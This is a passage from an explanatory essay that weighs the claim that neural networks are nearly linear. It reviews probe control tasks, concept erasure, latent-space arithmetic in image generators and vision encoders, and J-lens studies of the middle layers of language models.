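Tests on new data partly address this problem. The nonlinear maps worked on test sentences that weren't in the training data, so they had not just memorised the examples. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only new names. What the maps had learned therefore depended on particular names, whereas the hypothetical algorithm works for any two names.

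Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't completely prevent misleading results either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a rotation can seem to reveal a variable that the network doesn't use. Suppose that a language model's activation has one coordinate for the gender of the subject (−2 for "man", 2 for "woman") and another for grammatical number (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). Later layers ignore the gender coordinate and use the number coordinate to choose between "is" and "are". The activation is (−2, −1) for "the man next to the counter" and (2, −1) for "the woman next to the counter".

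If we now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, one of the new axes runs halfway between gender and number. Giving the man's activation the woman's value on that axis adds 2 to both of the old coordinates and turns (−2, −1) into (0, 1). The number coordinate is now positive, so the model continues with "are". Someone who saw only this result could conclude that the model picks the verb form by the subject's gender, but the output changed because the new axis combines gender, which doesn't affect the verb form, with number, which does.

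*Parasite Features* reports such false variables in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A successful swap is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a variable. A sensible extra check is to run the same search for an absurd variable, such as one that makes verbs agree with gender, and see whether that search also succeeds.

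### Do linear tools select linear findings?

Probes have had a similar problem for longer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) note that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that has lost no information about the input. High accuracy might then show what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents.

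Researchers can use a control task to check whether a probe is memorising labels. Suppose the probe has to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, the researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task, called its selectivity, therefore indicates how much it relies on memory.

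Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer therefore added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and 21.6 on the random labels. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, but the linear probe's 71.2% on random labels shows that it can memorise a lot too.

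Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one seems to represent a feature best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have given higher accuracy because it made each word's identity easier to read.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, and the best possible model for such a task is a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), two methods of comparison gave opposite results for one type of probe. It reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, while the other comparison indicated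 that it was the most selective.

A control is more useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a written chain of reasoning would let a model solve a task. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only the position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes were better than their controls at ranking successful activations above unsuccessful ones. The probability of ranking such a pair correctly was higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

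Untrained networks are another baseline. If a probe does equally well on random weights, its accuracy isn't evidence of anything the network learned in training. The linear probes on Othello-GPT did much better on the trained network than on a randomly initialised one. Results like these show that linear findings aren't always artefacts of the tool. But both baselines only test features that have already been found, so we can't use them to estimate how many were missed.

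Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, which one of Millidge's readers cited against him, that a linear description may well miss something. They tried to delete gender from two kinds of word representation, GloVe's fixed vectors and the activations of the language model BERT. The linear version of their method has two competing parts. One removes a direction from the vectors by projecting them onto the space perpendicular to it, and the other looks for a linear classifier that can still recover gender. The aim is to find a projection after which no linear classifier can do so.

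After linear erasure, a nonlinear classifier could still recover gender with over 99% accuracy. For example, one remaining coordinate might be −1 or 1 for masculine words and −3 or 3 for feminine words. No single threshold separates the two groups, but the squared values, 1 and 9, are easy to separate. The classifier used a kernel, a mathematical device that lets a linear method work with many such squares and products at once. Ravfogel and colleagues then repeated the contest between erasure and classifier with kernels on both sides. The new erasure protected against classifiers that used the same kernel, but other classifiers could still recover gender.

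This is strong evidence that gender isn't confined to one direction. It's weaker evidence against Millidge's view, because the remaining traces could be by-products that later layers don't use. But the traces still matter for control, because someone who deletes a direction to remove a concept can't assume the concept is gone.

Millidge concedes in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* that his view would fail if people notice only the linear features. Suppose, for example, that a network has 1,000 features and only 200 are linear, meaning that each has a direction. If researchers find 90% of the linear features but only 5% of the other 800, they will know of 180 linear features and 40 others. Linear features would then make up 82% of the known features but only 20% of all features.

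The research literature doesn't rule out a bias of this kind. In their survey, Lee and colleagues list eleven papers with examples that support the linear representation hypothesis and six with counterexamples, but more than thirty that assume it to justify a method. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. But most of the searches used linear maps, and a convincing example would be hard to find with nonlinear maps because of the theorem about unrestricted maps. Millidge counts the linear methods of neuroscience as evidence, but neuroscientists disagree about these methods too. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, some consider linear maps from brain activity to models too permissive and others consider them too restrictive.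 Training a network against linear tools might also change its features so that those tools can't detect them.

### What gives the view content

The view has to rule something out, and three restrictions together make it do so.

The most important restriction is that addition has to mean ordinary vector addition in the network's own activations. The encoder is then the network's actual earlier layers and the decoder its actual later ones, with no extra map in between. Without this restriction, an extra map could make additivity hold on any finite set of distinct points. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, a smooth invertible map could move the blue square to the point that additivity predicted and leave the other three shapes where they are. Multiplying all activations by an invertible matrix couldn't remove the error.

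Researchers also need to name the features before they look at the results. With thousands of possible directions, some will match a description by chance, and a person who looks for a description afterwards will usually find one. Naming the features in advance also lets researchers count failures, which they must do to calculate a figure like "90% linear". The list shouldn't be drawn from earlier successes with linear probes, because that would bias it toward linear features. Park and colleagues took most of their features from an existing benchmark, so their one failure is more informative than an isolated success would be.

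Finally, the tests have to use data that played no part in finding the directions, and the result can depend on how the new data differ. The nonlinear maps between Pythia and the naming algorithm passed a test on new sentences but failed one on new names. For additivity, the natural choice is to hold out a combination of features. We could measure the displacement from red to blue using only circles, add it to the activation of a red square, and check whether the later layers process the result as they would a blue square.

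Under these restrictions, the view is no longer true of every network. An untrained network can pass the unrestricted test perfectly, but the linear probes on Othello-GPT and the linear maps on Pythia worked much better on trained networks than on untrained ones. Those experiments measured whether a single feature can be read or swapped, which is less than Millidge's conjecture requires. Image generators allow a more direct test, because researchers can add two feature vectors and look at the resulting image.

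## Do features add and scale in the latent spaces of image models?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has the encoder, latent space and decoder that Millidge describes. Its encoder compresses a photograph into a latent vector, and its decoder rebuilds the photograph from that vector. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its decoder, called the generator, turns random vectors into images and is trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish these images from real photographs.

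### Smiles, glasses and turned heads

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, did arithmetic on the random vectors behind a GAN's faces. One of their sums was

z(man with glasses) − z(man without glasses) + z(woman without glasses),

which the generator turned into a woman with glasses. The same arithmetic on pixels gave a noisy overlap of misaligned faces. They also computed a "turn" vector from faces looking left and faces looking right, and adding portions of it to other faces turned their heads. The glasses example tests additivity, since it applies a displacement measured on men to a woman. But the evidence is a few pictures, with no success rate.

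The arithmetic was unstable when Radford and colleagues used one example of each kind, but reliable when they averaged three. The instability doesn't count against additivity, because two single faces aren't a counterfactual pair. They also differ in hair, pose and lighting, and the difference between their latent vectors includes all of these. If these other differences are random, averaging n faces of each kind shrinks them by a factor of √n, which is about 1.7 for three faces and 45 for 2,000.

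VAEs make large averages easy, because the encoder can compute a latent vector for any labelled photograph. *Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training* (2019) subtracted the average for 2,000 faces without a smile from the average for 2,000 smiling ones, and added the difference to a new face in steps:

z + αv, with α = 0, 0.1, …, 1.

*Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) added a smile vector, multiplied by α, to a face's latent vector. As α increased, the smile gradually became more obvious, while other attributes could stay the same. The method also produced vectors for baldness, black hair, eyeglasses, maleness and moustaches. In *Reconstructing Faces from fMRI Patterns using Deep Generative Neural Networks* (2018), subtracting a smile vector produced frowns. That vector came from the contrast between smiling and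 not smiling, so the frowns suggest that scaling continues past a neutral face.

Averaging can't remove differences that aren't random. If the women in the photographs smile more often than the men, the smile vector will contain some femininity, and adding it will make any face slightly more feminine. InterFaceGAN, a method from 2019, tries to correct for such mixtures. Its developers fitted a flat boundary between, say, young and old faces in a GAN's latent space and moved faces across it at right angles. If this also gave people glasses, they used

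v(age) − (v(age) · v(glasses)) v(glasses)

instead, where both vectors have length one. The new vector is perpendicular to the glasses direction. The correction works only if the researcher knows which features are mixed together.

StyleGAN, a face generator from Nvidia, first passes its random input vector through eight layers that map it to a second latent space, whose shape training can adjust. The layers are there because a GAN's random inputs usually follow a smooth distribution without gaps, while some combinations of features are missing from the training photographs. If the training set contains no bearded children, for example, a generator working directly from the random inputs has to distort its mapping from inputs to images to avoid producing them. To measure how linear the second space was, StyleGAN's developers took tiny steps between latent vectors and added up how much the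 picture changed at each step, as judged by another network. They also checked how well a linear classifier could read attributes such as gender from the latent vector. The second space did better than the random input on both measures. In Millidge's terms, the eight layers act as an encoder, and the arithmetic works better on their output than on their input.

### Training a network to be linear

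Goroshin, Mathieu and LeCun (2015), in *Learning to Linearize Under Uncertainty*, made linearity an explicit goal of training. Their network encodes two video frames separately and predicts the latent vector of the third by continuing in a straight line:

z(3) = 2z(2) − z(1).

A decoder turns this vector into a picture, and training reduces the difference between that picture and the real third frame. The decoder could turn many latent vectors into the same picture, so a good prediction doesn't guarantee a straight path. Goroshin and colleagues therefore also penalised the angle between consecutive displacements. The penalty wouldn't work alone either, because the encoder could satisfy it while ignoring the video.

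When a spot of light moves steadily across three pixels, each brightens and dims in turn, so the pixel values trace a curve. Such an encoder has to learn to turn this curve into a line, which it can do by outputting the spot's position. To make this easier, Goroshin and colleagues built in an operation that outputs the strength and location of the strongest response in a region.

They trained one version on simulated videos of rotating objects, decoded points between and beyond the encoded frames, and report that the results showed a linearised representation. This is evidence that a network can learn to scale a feature but, like the Linearizer, it can't support Millidge's conjecture about ordinary training. A straight line in latent space also can't represent a full turn, because the object looks the same at the end as at the start, and an encoder that sees only the current frame must give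 both the same latent vector.

### The bottleneck of diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. In many of these models, the network that predicts the noise is a U-Net, which shrinks the picture to a small set of numbers and then enlarges it again. *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) used the activation h at the U-Net's narrowest point as a latent space and called it h-space.

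Editing a diffusion model is harder than editing a GAN. Each step combines P, an estimate of the finished picture, with D, a term that points back toward the current noisy one. If an edit shifts the predicted noise in both, the two changes nearly cancel and the final picture hardly differs. Kwon and colleagues therefore changed h only for P:

next picture = c · P(h + Δh) + D(h),

where c is a number fixed in advance for each step. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that the edit applies only during an interval in which the model generates the picture's high-level content.

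Kwon and colleagues report that the same Δh changes an attribute in the same way in all images, that the attribute changes linearly with Δh, that image quality doesn't suffer, and that the required shift is almost the same at every step. They tested the method on faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and portraits from art, without retraining the models. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) also added a smile with a difference vector in h-space. It reports that editing works without the special treatment of P, though the effect is weaker.

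Kwon and colleagues found their shifts using CLIP, a model that gives an image and its caption similar vectors. They looked for a Δh that moved the image's CLIP vector in the same direction as the text's CLIP vector moves when "face" is changed to "smiling face". They therefore already assumed that differences between CLIP vectors are meaningful, and the shifts they found are partly a product of that assumption.

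These results support scaling and correct decoding, but h-space doesn't quite fit the formula y = g(z). *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* notes that h determines most of the high-level content but does not completely specify the image. A U-Net has connections that carry detail around the bottleneck to the decoder, and it computes a new h from the current image at every step, so the latent is a series of vectors. Many newer image generators are transformers without such a bottleneck, so these results may not apply to them.

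The noisy pictures could also serve as a latent space, since the model computes the final image from them. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes this space as warped and relies on the more uniform h-space to find directions that work across images. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* tries to improve the geometry during training by adding a loss that penalizes distortions of distances and angles. So whether a diffusion model's latent space is linear depends on which space we treat as the latent space.

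### Straight lines and shortest paths

A smooth series of faces can look convincing even if the decoder bends the space considerably. To measure the bending, we can treat a picture as a point with one coordinate per pixel value. The decoder's possible outputs then form a surface among all possible pictures. A small step dz in the latent space moves the picture by J dz, where J is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives at z, and the squared length of that movement is

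dzᵀ JᵀJ dz.

If JᵀJ is the same everywhere, straight lines in the latent space give the shortest paths along the surface. If it varies, a curved path through the latent space can change the picture less in total than a straight one.

A decoder that turns two latent numbers a and b into the point (a, b, a² − b²) produces a saddle-shaped surface. The straight latent line from (−3, −3) to (3, −3) becomes a path on the surface that drops from height 0 to −9 and climbs back up, and this path is 19.5 long. A route made of two straight segments through (0, 0) stays at height 0 and is only 8.5 long. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, trained a small VAE on points from this saddle. The VAE learned its own latent coordinates, in which the shortest path they found was about 35% shorter than the path produced by the straight line.

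Shao and colleagues then tried VAEs with 32 latent dimensions on celebrity faces and photographs of house numbers, and the shortest paths were only a little shorter than the straight lines. They also checked how well each kind of distance groups similar images, using a score that is 1 when all the squared distance lies between groups. For faces grouped by hair colour and open or closed mouth, the score was 0.778 with shortest paths and 0.764 with straight lines. For digits, it was 0.9025 and 0.9021.

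Shao and colleagues conclude that these surfaces have surprisingly little curvature. In geometry, though, a surface without curvature need not be a plane. A rolled-up sheet of paper counts as flat because rolling it doesn't change distances measured along the paper. Straight lines in latent space can also correspond to curves on a flat surface. For example, if points on a flat map are located by their distance and compass bearing from a fixed point, most straight lines in those coordinates are curves on the map. The direct comparison of path lengths is therefore better evidence of an approximately linear latent space than the small curvature is.

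Even that comparison doesn't quite test Millidge's conjecture, because it measures distance in pixels. As with the spot of light, the pixel values trace a curve even when the feature changes steadily, such as when glasses slide down someone's nose. Shao and colleagues came closer to testing the conjecture with their analogies. They took the displacement from blond faces with closed mouths to blond faces with open mouths and applied it to another blond face, once by plain addition and once by a method that follows the surface. The results looked very similar. But because the new face was also blond, this example doesn't show whether the displacement also works for people with black hair.

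Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained VAEs on handwritten digits and found that straight-line distances were misleading. A standard clustering method had to sort the latent vectors of three digits into groups, and they scored its accuracy with each kind of distance:

| Digits | Straight-line distance | Distance along the surface |
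|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

The straight line from a 0 to a 1 also produced an abrupt change, while the shortest path gave a smoother one.

The two groups measured different things. A VAE's decoder can output both a picture and its uncertainty about each pixel. Shao and colleagues used only the picture, whereas Arvanitidis and colleagues used

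JᵀJ for the picture + JᵀJ for the uncertainty.

They also replaced the usual estimate of uncertainty with one that grows away from the training data, and they chose a setting that controls how quickly distances change with this uncertainty. Paths through regions without data become long, so the shortest paths go around those regions. Some of the curvature they found is therefore a result of their definition. The definition is still reasonable, because we can't trust a decoder where it had no training data, and samples from such regions came out blurry. The same problem limits scaling, since a large enough α will push a face's latent vector out of the region that the decoder learned.

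The data probably matter too. A face halfway between two faces is usually a plausible face, but no digit looks halfway between a 0 and a 1. Both results are compatible with a latent space that is nearly flat within one kind of picture and strongly curved between kinds.

### Is "three" the same direction for digits and fingers?

The successful arithmetic on faces used only one kind of picture, so we can't tell from it whether a direction works across different kinds. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested this on 46 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector for use in other tasks. They studied ten changes, such as the change from two to three, and call each kind of picture a regime. For two to three, the regimes were handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots.

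True counterfactual pairs are rare in photographs, so Sonthalia and colleagues constructed approximate ones. Within each regime, they matched every image of two with an image of three so that the total distance between the matched vectors was as small as possible. If Δ₁, …, Δₙ are the displacements of the n pairs, the direction consistency of the regime is

the average over k of cos(Δₖ, mean of all the other Δs).

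Leaving out pair k keeps it from influencing the direction it is tested against. They also compared the displacements in one regime with the mean displacement in another. As a baseline, they replaced the test pairs with random pairs from all the images for that concept. They counted a result only if it beat the baseline in a statistical test, with a stricter threshold for concepts with more regimes.

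| Change | Above baseline within a regime | Above baseline across regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Ancient to modern | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Bright to dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| Ripe to unripe | 100.0% | 68.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Cooked to raw | 97.8% | 44.7% |
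| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All tests | 99.1% | 52.2% |

Sonthalia and colleagues use the term "fragmented linearity" for linearity that holds within regimes but is weak or absent across them. They suggest that results are good for dogs and horses because a horse, for example, has the same shape in a photograph and a sketch. Wrinkles likewise indicate age on both faces and hands, but three fingers and the digit 3 share no such visible cue.

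The 99.1% is less impressive than it looks, because if the average vectors for two and three differ at all, the displacements will tend to point from one average to the other, and with enough images direction consistency will beat a random baseline. In an image classifier trained on labelled pictures, direction consistency for two to three was moderate, with cosines between 0.45 and 0.59 within the four regimes. At a cosine of 0.5, the part of a displacement perpendicular to the shared direction is 1.7 times as large as the part along it. Some of the perpendicular part may come from imperfect matching, since a handwritten 2 and 3 can also differ in style and stroke width.

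The results across regimes are more informative, because they require the average displacements in two regimes to align. But the percentages depend on sample size. Most attributes, including wetness, had only 30 images for each regime and value, compared with 100 for counting and about 151 for dogs and horses, so some of the dry-to-wet failures may be weak alignments that the test couldn't detect.

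### Why stronger models are less fragmented

In the classifier, 8 of the 12 ordered pairs of regimes had no detectable shared direction for the change from two to three, and 11 had none for the change from clean to dirty. In CLIP, the counts were 0 and 1. For every concept, models among the 46 that were more consistent within regimes also tended to be more consistent across them. Sonthalia and colleagues interpret this as a gradual convergence toward abstract representations, without claiming that either kind of consistency causes the other.

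We would expect some of this correlation from the measure itself. The consistency across two regimes is roughly the cosine between their average directions multiplied by the consistency within the regime tested. A model with less scatter will therefore score higher on both, even if its directions are no better aligned. To correct for this, we can divide the consistency across regimes by the consistency within the tested regime, which leaves the cosine. For dots and spheres, this cosine is only about 0.1 in the classifier, compared with about 0.7 in SigLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained on images and text. These are rough estimates, but the difference is too large for scatter alone to explain. The same calculation gives only about 0.15 for dots and fingers in CLIP, so a shared direction can be statistically detectable and still be of little use for arithmetic.

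Captions are one plausible reason for the better alignment. The texts "3 fingers" and "the digit 3" share a symbol, and training a model to match pictures to text may lead it to represent the pictures in a way that reflects this. But captions can't be the whole explanation. A masked autoencoder, which learns without text by filling in hidden parts of images, had a stronger shared direction than CLIP for clean and dirty kitchens and rooms. For the change from two to three, however, the autoencoder shared a direction only between dots and spheres.

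Sonthalia and colleagues also used the directions as probes. They measured a direction in one regime and used it to classify images in another, after estimating the midpoint from five labelled images of each class. Accuracy was higher in models with more consistency across regimes, so the shared directions carry usable information. The probes still need some labels from the new regime to estimate the midpoint.

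### Adding concepts in CLIP

Direction consistency doesn't depend on the lengths of displacements, so it doesn't test additivity. Sonthalia and colleagues cite two studies of CLIP that test it. Trager and colleagues studied representations in which the vectors for simple concepts sum to the vector for their combination. Berasi and colleagues extended this work to images and found that CLIP's image vectors are approximately additive after a projection.

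The projection is necessary because users normally scale CLIP vectors to length one, which places them on a sphere. Suppose that z represents a clean kitchen, u is the displacement to "dirty" and v is the displacement to "carpet". If z, z + u, z + v and z + u + v all have length one, then expanding the squared lengths gives

u · v = 0.

The two displacements can therefore add exactly on the sphere only if they are perpendicular. They cannot scale exactly, because z + ku has length one for at most two values of k. Berasi and colleagues avoid these limits by projecting the vectors onto a flat space that touches the sphere, much as a town map ignores the curvature of the Earth.

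An extra map can make almost any network look linear, but this one is fairly harmless because the geometry of the sphere determines its form. The result is good evidence that CLIP represents some combinations of concepts by approximately adding their vectors, though it concerns only the encoder.

### One latent space or several

Millidge's view assumes a single vector v for each feature, but if linearity is fragmented, v depends on the kind of picture. We could still edit an image by adding the appropriate vector, but we would first have to identify what kind of picture it is, and the rule "add v₁ to digits and v₂ to fingers" is not linear in z.

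Treating "one more finger" and "one more dot" as separate features, each with its own direction, could preserve linearity, but it would add a new direction for every kind of picture and would not help us predict anything about the next kind. Relabelling also rescued linearity in Othello-GPT, but there "mine" and "yours" gave one simple description for the whole board. Separate features would also make control harder, because someone who wanted to remove a concept from a network would have to find its direction for every kind of picture, including kinds nobody had thought to test.

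## Do the layers of a language model divide into encoding, a latent space and decoding?

A VAE has an obvious latent space because its designers put a narrow bottleneck between the encoder and the decoder. A transformer language model has no bottleneck. Its residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so we could cut the network anywhere and call the part before the cut the encoder and the part after it the decoder. (The latent would then be a list of vectors, one for each token position, because later attention layers can draw on all earlier positions.)

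Dividing a language model this way is informative only if the layers on either side of a division do different work. Millidge's view would fit best if the early layers turned tokens into meanings, the middle layers held those meanings in a common format, and the last layers turned the result into the next token. Experiments support a rough version of this division, but the coordinates change from layer to layer, and much of the computation bypasses the part of the middle layers that researchers can read.

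### Joining the pieces of words

Language models often receive a word in pieces that mean little by themselves. Researchers call recombining these pieces detokenization. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied it by splitting English words that a model normally reads as one token, such as "table" into "ta" and "ble". They compared the activation at the last piece with the activation for the intact word, using layer 30 of Llama 2's 32 layers. A cosine similarity near 1 between the two means the model has recovered the word.

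The similarity also predicts whether the model will continue a split word as it would the intact word. Among the 20% of split words with the highest similarity, the model's most likely next token matched the one for the intact word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% among the lowest 20%. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama predicted continuations such as "technology", but when it was split into "advance" and "d", Llama predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet".

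Busigin and Pinter looked for the layers responsible using pairs of words that share their second piece. The model recovers "poor" well from "po" and "or" (0.91), but "error" badly from "err" and "or" (0.48). They copied one component's output from the "poor" run into the "error" run and measured how far the final activation moved toward "poor". Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap on average. The same intervention on ordinary phrases like "the cat" and "a cat" closed only about 6%.

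For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the output of the same layer's feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward part combines the two. This combination is nonlinear, as expected, because the meaning of "error" isn't the sum of the meanings of "err" and "or".

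Busigin and Pinter report the same two stages in twelve models from eight families, always within the first 6 to 30% of the layers. The range depends mainly on how a model represents word order. Their method compares each split word with an unsplit version of it, so it can't show how models assemble words that are always split.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens is one way to read what the later layers do with the words the model has assembled. It applies the unembedding unchanged to a middle layer, so it relies on features having the same direction there as in the last layer. This works near the end of the network, but in earlier layers it often produces meaningless fragments.

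Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced this assumption with a measurement on Anthropic's Claude models. Suppose that we add a tiny vector δ to the residual stream at layer l and position t. The last activation at a position t′, which can be t or any later position, then changes by about Jδ, where J is a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. J differs from text to text, so they average it over 1,000 texts and over all pairs of positions:

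J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), with t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation h at layer l, they compute

scores = U norm(J_l h),

where U is the unembedding and "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally applies before it. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. A single matrix, J_l, has replaced all the layers after l. If J_l is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, we get the logit lens back. Each row of U J_l is the J-lens vector of one token, and the dot product of that vector with h gives the token's score, apart from the rescaling.

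In Millidge's terms, J_l is a linear stand-in for the decoder. Being able to compute it doesn't show that the decoder is linear, because any smooth function has derivatives that we can average. The J-lens is worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token through most of the network, but it is better at finding concepts that the model could mention later.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in his response in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). After "Michael Jordan", the word "basketball" is unlikely to come next but likely to come soon. The J-lens can find it because its average includes later positions.

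A third method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map for each layer to match the model's final output. This training makes it good at predicting that output, but it often misses the intermediate steps. On a prompt that required identifying Mars before giving its colour, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens showed "red" from the start of the middle layers, without the intermediate step of "Mars".

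### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100 by depth. Up to about layer 38, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they tend to correspond to abstract concepts, which often persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, they switch to the token the model is about to produce.

In one test, a language model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", readouts from the middle layers gave "orange" and "fruit", while readouts from the last layers gave "edly", the next piece of the word.

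Gurnee and colleagues found similar boundaries when they compared the J-lens vectors themselves. For each layer, they calculated how similar every token's vector is to every other token's, then compared these similarities between layers. The layers fell into an early, a middle and a late block. The division looks sharper in the published results than it is in the network, partly because the comparison covers only 25 evenly spaced layers. In some models the transitions are more gradual.

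All these measures depend on the J-lens, so the noise in the early layers could be a failure of the lens. Early layers do contain information that a linear method can read. In the detokenization experiments, a single direction in the early activations ranked a recovered word above an unrecovered one about 94% of the time. But the J-lens finds only what the model might output as words, which may not include this kind of information.

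One experiment located the start of the middle band without the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the input vector of a country's name with a mixture of two countries:

(1 − α) e(B) + α e(A), with α between 0 and 1.

They put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …" and recorded where each layer's activation lay on the line between pure B and pure A. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly along the line as α increased. From about layer 38 onward, increasing α left it near one end until it jumped to the other.

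The encoder is therefore strongly nonlinear, which Millidge's view allows. The experiment doesn't show whether the latent space is nonlinear too, because the mixing took place at the input. Testing that would require mixing two activations in a middle layer and seeing what the remaining layers do with the result. Those layers may handle it badly, since even mixed inputs rarely produced an activation halfway between two countries.

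Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with publicly available weights. He is convinced that the middle layers store intermediate results in readable directions. He is not convinced by all the finer claims about their structure, and he suspects that some of them won't hold in other models.

### Swapping concepts in the middle layers

A readable concept might still be one that later layers ignore. To check, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged concepts while the model ran. They measured how much of the J-lens vectors v(s) and v(t) an activation contained, which gives two coefficients c(s) and c(t), and swapped the coefficients:

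h′ = h + (c(s) − c(t)) (v(t) − v(s)).

For example, if an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap changes it to 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and leaves everything else unchanged. Each swap therefore adds a multiple of a fixed vector, v(t) − v(s), and tests whether the rest of the network decodes the sum correctly.

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" normally leads to "8". Replacing the concept "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". On 50 factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

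Swapping intermediate concepts such as "spider" worked in earlier layers than swapping answers such as "8", by about 17% of the network's depth. The model therefore seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8". This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the vector for "spider" already contains some "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. On some of the prompts that Nanda examined in Qwen, however, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective.

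If the view is right, one direction should also serve many purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a single edit, swapping "France" for "China", that changed the model's answers for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan. But in the full test, which also included months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Doubling the size of the edit raised this to 101.

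The edits failed mainly when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. The J-lens vector may miss much of how a model represents a number, or the model may do small-number arithmetic in some other way. Doubling the edits improved the results, which suggests that the original edits often moved the activation too little and that J-lens vectors only approximate feature directions.

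### Do different languages share the middle layers?

If the middle layers represent meanings rather than words, they should represent the same content similarly in different languages. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Readouts from the middle layers included "big" and "bigger" in English, alongside the Chinese answer and the word "Chinese". Replacing the English "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long". They also cite Wendler and colleagues, who had decoded English-aligned intermediate representations from texts in other languages.

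The middle layers could be closer to English than to other languages, or they could use a code shared across languages that looks English through a lens that can only produce tokens. Either way, the successful swap shows that the later layers can turn a direction associated with an English word into a Chinese word. This fits the view that a decoder takes a meaning and a language and produces the appropriate word, though one antonym can't show how general this is.

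Changing a model's representation of a language can change its answers about that language without changing the language it writes in. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" at the question that followed. The model then named French as the language of the passage, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

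The length of a line behaves similarly. A model that continues text with regular line breaks has to keep track of how many characters it has written on the current line. Swapping the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer to a direct question about the length, in one case from 46 to 65, but did not change where the model broke the line.

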